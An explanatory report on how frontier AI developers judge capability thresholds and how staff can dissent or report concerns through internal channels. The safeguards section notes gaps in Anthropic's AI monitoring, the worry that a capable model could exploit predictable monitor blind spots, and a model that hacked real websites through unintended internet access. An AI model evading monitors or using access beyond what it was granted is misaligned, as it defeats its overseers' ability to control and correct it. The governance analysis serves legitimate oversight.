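# Employee Dissent over AI Capability Thresholds and the Whistleblower Protections for Frontier AI Staff

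## How a developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and decide for themselves whether the model has them. Some employees think their company has made the wrong decision about a model, and whistleblower law may help protect those who say so.

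### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of what such systems can do. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines it as a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA policy archive).

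A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which abilities count as dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in the framework, that requires stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released the first version of its framework in September 2023. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company then committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

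Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. One of its thresholds concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic describes a well-funded team that uses the model to take a weapon from design to release, instead of having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A lower threshold covers help with known weapons for people with a basic technical education, and neither definition includes a test score.

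The consequences of crossing a threshold vary by company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk before a model with "High" capability is released, and during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability. Anthropic's promises are looser than they were in 2023. Since February 2026, it has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Its own plan for the novel-weapons threshold is to extend its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, to a wider range of biological and chemical uses.

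Both companies also keep a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework with tiers that correspond to its thresholds. An employee who thinks the company has broken its framework may therefore need to work out which of the two documents it has broken.

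### The steps of a determination

A determination is the developer's decision that a given model has or has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model that the company opened to vetted users in September, contains a full one. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model.)

Anthropic's staff evaluate several snapshots of a model during training, and then the version they mean to release. For biology and chemistry, they used automated tests, which set the model a task and score the result. Specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence also tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. In a separate exercise, five biologists were paired with people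 skilled in using language models and had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists.

A test detects only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation, so a developer has to decide when they have tried hard enough. Because a finished model refuses many dangerous requests, the experts generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot that lacked the usual safeguards. Even the snapshot sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's, which modestly lowered the company's confidence in its conclusion. Results also depend on the test set-up. On a task of modelling and designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when testers gave it eight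 graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Even when testers use such techniques, a colleague can always object that a determined attacker would try harder.

Staff then have to interpret the results, which were mixed for Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable ability. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA that evades screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test is a good guide to whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Two chemistry experts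 rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third rated it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. In the crop disease exercise, the specialists' plans scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, mostly for qualitative reasons. The model rarely came up with new ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, occasionally misreported published findings, and produced laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. No expert had rated any model at 4. These reasons seem sensible, but nobody could have derived the verdict from the scores alone, and Anthropic itself calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. When the company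 reached the same verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but he still wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

Test scores count for even less at the threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer meets this threshold when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic no longer ran the tests on Mythos 5.1. Its determination relied most on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model daily and did not find it close to replacing them. The previous version of the policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level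 AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out even this lower threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told investors it had met the current threshold, a judgment based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

A developer must also decide how much safety margin to leave. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning well before a larger model could become dangerous. By late 2024 Anthropic had found that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind, and in one domain it was relying on observation and rough estimates instead. It now leaves a margin in other ways. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the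 lower threshold, for known weapons, so it treats the model as if it does. It decided that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but still applied wider restrictions on biology than it had placed on weaker models. This caution makes the decision somewhat less contentious, because many of the safeguards apply either way. But when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, the company may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed it.

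At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who know the test results best then make a recommendation to more senior people, who decide. Anthropic's published procedure is for its risk reports, which cover all its current models and appear every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and they make the final determination. They then send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. For decisions about developing or releasing particular models, the policy makes the officer responsible for approval and for "judgment calls" on what the policy means. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal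 safety leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends anything from release to further testing, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Last, the developer publishes the result. SB 53 requires large developers to release a summary of their risk assessments no later than the model, though they may redact trade secrets and security-related material. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who hold regular clearance, so many employees can see evidence that the public cannot. Outside evaluators sometimes see it too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic's current policy requires such a review when a report covers a model that the company has concluded is over the automated-research threshold and the public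 version omits important information. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but otherwise the company's own determination helps decide whether an outsider must check its reasoning.

### When a member of staff disagrees

Suppose that a biologist on the testing team concludes from an exercise like the one on crop disease that the model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Graders could not tell the work of generalists using the model from that of specialists, and she counts that as substituting for scarce expertise. Her manager disagrees, because the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed, and a real weapons programme would involve many such trade-offs. Both have the same data, and neither has lied or skipped a step. They differ over how much 16 hours of planning can show about months of laboratory work, and perhaps over whether it would be worse to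 declare the threshold crossed when it hasn't been or to miss that it has.

Her stated disagreement is dissent. Dissent includes objecting to the determination or to the reasoning behind it, so she would also be dissenting if she agreed with the determination but thought the tests too weak to support it. She can raise her objection in comments on the draft or in a meeting, and most dissent probably goes no further.

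Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act on it, inside the company or in government. The biologist would be blowing the whistle if she told a state official that the model's release put the public at risk, or told the company's compliance staff that her manager had altered the ratings. A complaint that her manager weighed genuine evidence badly is different, but it may still imply a danger if she is right about the model. That overlap causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

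Leaking is passing confidential material to outsiders without permission, typically to a journalist and often anonymously. If the biologist sent the unredacted test results to a newspaper, she would be leaking them, however good her motives. Someone who resigns in protest leaves the job because of a decision and makes the reason known. The biologist could do this without revealing any secret, but she would lose her salary and her access to the evidence, so she could no longer argue the point from inside when the next model is tested.

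An employee may do several of these things in turn, or two at once, such as resigning and reporting the company to a regulator on the same day. Whether she has any legal protection can depend on which of them she has done. For example, she may be able to give a document safely to a public authority, but could lose her job or be sued if she gives it to a reporter.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that departs from its own rules can be breaking the law. It also protects some of these developers' employees when they report certain risks. The biologist would need to know whether she is one of those employees and whether her disagreement counts as a protected report.

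## What people disagree about when a threshold is judged

The biologist and her manager disagreed about what a set of results showed, but people can disagree about other things when a company judges a threshold. They may read its wording differently. They may disagree about the burden of proof, with one wanting evidence that the model has crossed the threshold and the other wanting evidence that it hasn't. They may agree about the model's abilities but dispute whether the safeguards are good enough. Or they may agree on all the technical questions, but one may object that the company tells the public something different from what it believes internally.

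Each of these disagreements takes different evidence to settle, so it helps to distinguish them. But one argument can involve several of them, as a 2026 dispute over the speed of Anthropic's research did.

### The "factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the models the company had on July 15 and assessed whether they had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A developer can meet that threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

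Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about 2 than as below 2.

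Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 times the normal rate from double the normal rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubled rate as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power for training and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain, which the policy calls effective scale-up. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, and at 1.97 times the normal rate it would be about 76-fold.

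In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold".

Those two opinions are compatible because Anthropic regards a doubling as "a potential early warning" of the outcome it fears most. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of that outcome, in which AI research accelerates itself until a single year brings an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times. An employee who sided with METR would therefore be claiming that Anthropic should have judged the warning threshold met. This is a weaker claim than that the models were dangerous, and the difference may affect her legal protection.

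### What the evidence shows

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

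The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

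The answer also depends on which models a person knows about. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The recent unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. So an employee who knows about the unreleased models and an outside critic who doesn't could reason equally well and reach different conclusions.

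People who accept the speed-up can still disagree about its cause. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. This looks like ordinary scientific disagreement, which more data might narrow.

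### Asking the staff

Anthropic relies more on its own researchers' opinions now that its models have outgrown the automated research tests. The evidence it considered for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, included a survey of 18 people, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any model before it.

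Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey of this kind to help argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR replied in May 2026 that the survey provided little evidence either way. It said that too few people had taken part and that the answer options were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no".

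METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. But METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report to rely on. An employee could have taken the same position, and it would have counted as dissent even though she accepted the determination. METR recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and prepared a second version of its review to cover the changes.

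By August the company had an additional measure, CoBench, which asks a model to find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A dissenter can at least dispute a number like that. Mowshowitz also noticed that a substantial number of engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, although Anthropic did not think it could replace the whole research staff, especially the senior researchers.

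Staff opinion is even harder to interpret when staff are asked how much faster AI makes them. In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also seems at first sight to contradict METR's own estimate that progress had only doubled.

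In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) shows how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She points out that AI progress comes partly from computing power, which faster researchers do not increase. In the policy's example, if computing power still grows only threefold in the year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to bring the total gain to 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

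Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model that assumes labour and experiments matter equally, with progress rising with the square root of each. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast without more experiments, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the figure to around 10, close to what the staff said.

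This makes the poll more believable, but still not good evidence. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and a different assumption about experiments would change it a lot. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation is more useful as a warning against the common mistake of assuming that progress has doubled because a researcher feels twice as productive. Anthropic has said that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not be enough to double progress.

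### What the wording means

Two people could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether the threshold was met. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its current pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger. The company might not have doubled its pace relative to its fastest earlier stretch.

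The policy also refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", while METR's main estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Models could improve quickly at tasks with a clear right answer and more slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running. Whether that would count as a doubling depends partly on how "aggregate capabilities" is interpreted.

Other wording in the policy supports an earlier crossing. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubled rate to meet the threshold, so the doubling need not have happened yet. Cotra read the policy alongside METR's public findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but Cotra quotes the company's filing for investors as stating only that it "may imminently meet" it. If Anthropic did expect the doubling soon, an employee could argue that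 the company's own definition already applied. Her manager could answer that "may" expresses a possibility, while the policy requires an expectation.

Whether a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons can depend on how the threshold is worded. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers, but found that they did not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, the same models might well have crossed the threshold. A biologist could accept every test result and still object to the decision because she disagreed with the new definition.

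Mowshowitz thinks substitution for experts is a reasonable scenario to put first, but worries that Anthropic may overlook other ways a model could help. He also expects developers to treat their thresholds loosely, finding a way round the rule if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and acting as though a model had crossed if it seems dangerous but technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when that seems silly, because people under pressure to release a model are good at finding reasons why the threshold shouldn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for a change when a model is about to trigger the rule.

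### Proving a crossing or ruling it out

Anthropic and METR agreed about more than their public statements suggested. Anthropic wrote privately that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2, and METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. They differed mainly over what to do with that uncertainty. In August, "not yet" was a defensible answer if someone had to prove that the models had crossed the threshold, but not if the company had to rule it out.

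Anthropic's policy requires stronger evidence that progress is doubling than that AI is the cause. The company meets the threshold if it determines that progress has doubled or will double, but it need only be "plausible" that much of the doubling comes from automation.

In other cases, Anthropic has acted without waiting for proof. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger weapons safeguards as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out the need for them. It treats Mythos 5.1 in much the same way at the threshold for known weapons. If that precaution is unnecessary, the main effect is that the filters block some legitimate scientists.

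Precaution would require more work at the automated-research threshold. By the time it reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work, and have AI check the logs for problems such as security threats or suspicious behaviour by staff. It also plans to make its own testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to finishing this work, and that even finishing it would not be enough. A company in that position has a reason to prefer the standard under which it has not yet crossed the threshold, even if everyone involved is honest.

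There is a reasonable case for requiring proof that a model has crossed a threshold. Once models have outgrown the tests, staff may be unable to rule out much, and a threshold that every new model might have crossed no longer helps anyone decide what to do. But this argument is weaker for a threshold meant as an early warning, which should come before anyone is certain. METR's reading seems better here, since the central estimate is just under 2 and the company itself calls a higher figure plausible.

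### Whether the safeguards are enough

Sometimes a model's abilities are hardly in dispute. Anthropic already applies its weapons safeguards to its strongest models. Yet The Next Web reported that the company had let contractors hold 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off, and that it had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year. An employee could object to either decision without showing that anyone had misjudged a threshold, but she would need to show who had access to the unfiltered model, what they could have done with it and what other protection was in place.

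Similar questions arise about models that the public never uses. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best Mythos models at the time. But its staff use the model, and it could do harm inside the company. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

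Anthropic relies partly on AI monitors to catch such behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Claude models check much of the internal activity, but only a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in one group and a fraction of 1% of some other traffic. Another stage then cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers examine about 50 of the remaining cases a week by hand. In two of Anthropic's evaluations, however, this filtering also removed most of the genuine problems.

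Anthropic and Mowshowitz largely agree about what Anthropic's current models can do but disagree about how much the safeguards would catch. Anthropic argues that the models probably cannot misbehave covertly, so serious misalignment would tend to show up somewhere. It also gave Model 2 a limited trial, in areas with better controls, before wider internal use. Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably cannot hide much yet, but he worries that the monitors may miss problems in a predictable pattern, which a more capable model could learn to exploit. He points out that Anthropic had failed to notice that a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. In three of them the model hacked real websites, and the company found out only when it reviewed its records.

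An employee and her manager could agree that Model 2 is extremely capable, and even that it has crossed every relevant threshold, but disagree about whether anyone can control it. Their dispute would be more about safeguards and release than about a threshold, so a ruling that the threshold determination was correct would not reassure her. Keeping the model internal would satisfy someone who mainly fears misuse by the public, but not someone who fears automated research, because that happens inside the company.

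### Whether the public account matches the internal one

An employee who had read both versions of the August report could have made a simpler complaint than any of these. The public was told "not yet", while the company's own experts thought the answer might be yes. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not obviously false, but it left out the doubt that readers needed to know about to judge how close the company was to the threshold. The employee could make this complaint by comparing the two passages, without working out how fast AI was really progressing.

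METR had unusually good access for an outsider. Its staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, at the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

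Anthropic could also redact any non-public information before METR published. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

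According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds as the company. This is a serious defence, because detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research could teach competitors to do the same and so increase the risk the threshold is meant to warn about. But the redactions also leave the public with the least evidence on the question where the company's statement is hardest to check. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

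The number of redactions is a poor guide to a company's openness, because reviewers who see less sensitive material have less to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR and was published without redactions. But the reviewers worked only from the internal report, without the wider access their colleagues had, and Anthropic had the right to block publication entirely.

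Under Anthropic's policy, whether an outside review is required depends partly on how much the redactions in the public account hide. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgment. Anthropic notes that many employees will have read the unredacted version and can raise concerns if they think the public one leaves out too much.

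## Raising a disagreement inside the company

An employee who thinks her company has judged a threshold wrongly will usually start by arguing with her manager or with the people who wrote the assessment. If that fails, she can turn to a formal channel for compliance or review. In a compliance channel, an investigator decides whether anybody broke a rule, while in a review channel, someone with the power to change the determination considers the evidence again. A company can follow every rule and still get a determination wrong, so an objection that deserves to succeed in a review may fail in a compliance investigation.

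Useful questions about any such channel are whether it accepts "I think this determination is wrong" or only "someone broke a rule", who responds to the objection, whether the decision-makers and the board see it in writing, and whether the employee can appeal.

### Commenting on a risk report at Anthropic

The closest thing Anthropic has to a review channel is the comment stage of its risk reports, where an employee can simply write that the conclusion is wrong. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comment before they decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards. This creates a good written record, but Anthropic does not promise to answer a comment or explain why it did not change the decision, and the policy gives the commenter no appeal.

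The board and the trust normally see the objection too late to affect the decision. The company needs their approval only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. In that situation, a dissenter's comments would presumably reach them while they could still say no.

Months can also pass between risk reports. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes its determinations on individual models in system cards, and the policy sets out no comment stage for those, though staff may well comment anyway. Someone who objects to a model's release may therefore have to wait for the next risk report before anyone is obliged to send her objection to the board, and by then customers may have been using the model for months. For some models used internally between reports, the next report must discuss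 whether the decision to use them still looks reasonable in light of new information. This gives a dissenter a second chance, though the same people approve that report too.

An employee who wants to object needs to see the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It then narrowed that guarantee because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The reasons are understandable, but fewer people may now be able to make a well-informed objection.

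An employee cannot demand an outside review of a report, but her comments might persuade the trust to ask for one. The reviewers would then have to say whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims.

### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's compliance channel has firmer rules. Staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy under their own names or anonymously. They can choose who receives the report from options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, correct any breach and protect the staff member from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. The policy does not mention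 an appeal for these reports or for comments.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy, complaints about the officer went to the company's president, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. AIWI also noted that the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach.

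A wrong determination does not in itself breach the policy, because the policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer, and they comply by making it. A dissenter would have to find a rule that they had broken, which is sometimes possible. For example, an employee who had heard executives predict a doubling of AI progress could report that the company had misapplied the word "expect" in its automated-research threshold.

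But the officer also interprets the policy, so even if another executive received her report, the outcome might depend on how the officer reads "expect". She might try to get the matter to a board member by calling it a complaint about the officer's conduct. It is unclear whether that would work, because the policy does not specify whether an honest judgment counts as conduct.

If she objects to the wording itself, she needs to persuade the chief executive and the officer to propose a change, which the board must approve in consultation with the trust. Informal criticism has had some success. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its automated-research threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, after readers pointed out that the text could mean either.

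About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review explicitly excludes whether the company reached the right conclusions.

### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI Safety Concerns, which are good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include inadequate safeguards and new risks from a model's capabilities. An employee can therefore say that a model is more dangerous than the company has decided, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. OpenAI would prefer her to try ordinary discussion first, but she can go to its Compliance team at any time or use an anonymous reporting line. She is acting in good faith if she reasonably believes the concern deserves more attention.

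Compliance then examines the concern with people who know the subject, to check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. Compliance may conclude that this is the case, or pass the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and warns that some employees will not be fully satisfied with the result.

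Employees can therefore use the channel to dispute a judgment, but the review that follows is mostly about procedure. An employee who can show that the Safety Advisory Group never saw an important result has a good chance of getting the judgment reconsidered. If she thinks the group saw the result and misunderstood it, Compliance may tell her that the right people have already dealt with it.

If her concern does reach the Safety Advisory Group, the group can ask for a "deep dive" when it judges whether a threshold has been met. This might include testing by human experts or an outside evaluation, and it could produce better evidence without anyone having to admit a mistake. But the group would often be reconsidering its own recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership would still make the final decision.

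The Safety and Security Committee is further from the original judgment. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure oblige its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. In principle, this should make them a good audience for a dissenter, because they are not allowed to weigh her argument against lost revenue. But the policy gives her no direct route to the committee, so Compliance or someone else has to decide to involve it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the researchers, dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the company's safety oversight groups only after they had lost their jobs.

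OpenAI documents the information sent to its Safety Advisory Group and the reasons for the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. Compliance tracks each concern. However, OpenAI does not promise that its leaders or directors will see a concern that Compliance has closed, whereas Anthropic promises to send its board the comments on a risk report. OpenAI's policy also does not mention an appeal.

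Another record, which OpenAI keeps under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, might help a dissenter more if she can get it. In it, the company explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. An employee who knew those conditions could argue that one of them had occurred, which is much easier to check than a general claim that the model is too dangerous. She could also point out that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

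Reports of misconduct go through a more formal process. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, gives it to an investigator without a conflict of interest, and normally provides an update within 30 days. If the allegations are serious enough, it may notify the board's Audit Committee.

The line between misconduct and a safety concern is awkward for an employee who thinks OpenAI has misapplied its Preparedness Framework. The policy treats intentional violations of the company's own AI safety rules as misconduct, but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. An honest mistake therefore seems likely to be handled through the less formal process, even though OpenAI promises in the framework to investigate reported noncompliance appropriately. If the mistake also broke the law, it would be misconduct regardless of intent. The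 employee would do well to say in her report which of these she is alleging.

### One objection in both channels

The choice of channel can matter a great deal, as the case of the biologist who disagreed with her manager about the crop disease exercise shows. Suppose she works at Anthropic and reports a breach of the policy, arguing that Mythos 5.1 has crossed the novel-weapons threshold although the company has declared that it hasn't. The investigator checks whether staff carried out the assessment and described the evidence, and whether the right people approved the conclusion. They did all of this, and the system card even includes the result she relies on. The investigator finds no breach, and the board learns of the report in the next quarterly update. Nobody has considered whether 16 hours of planning can show much about months of laboratory work.

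Now suppose she makes the same argument in her comments on the next risk report. Here she can ask for better evidence, such as a longer exercise with more than five biologists, in which some of the generalists work without the model. That would help show whether the generalists did well because of the model or because the task was easy. The chief executive and the officer could order the new exercise, treat the threshold as crossed in the meantime, or side with her manager, who could be right. But they would have her actual argument when they decided, though they would not have to reply to it.

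The compliance channel would be better if she had discovered that someone had left an expert's rating out of the report. An investigator can confirm the omission without knowing any biology, and the company can correct the report. However, adding one rating might not change the determination.

At OpenAI, she could raise her original objection as a safety concern. Compliance would want to know whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the results of the exercise and understood why she read them differently from her manager. If the group had, the matter might end there, so she would be wise to identify something specific that the group did not know, even if her real complaint is that it used poor judgment.

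### What outsiders can check

These questions are much harder to answer for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the three had published a whistleblowing policy by January 27, 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies in its AI Safety Index, that it had a policy but kept it private. When asked why, xAI said the policy applied only to its own employees. This is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to work there would also want to know what happens to staff who raise concerns.

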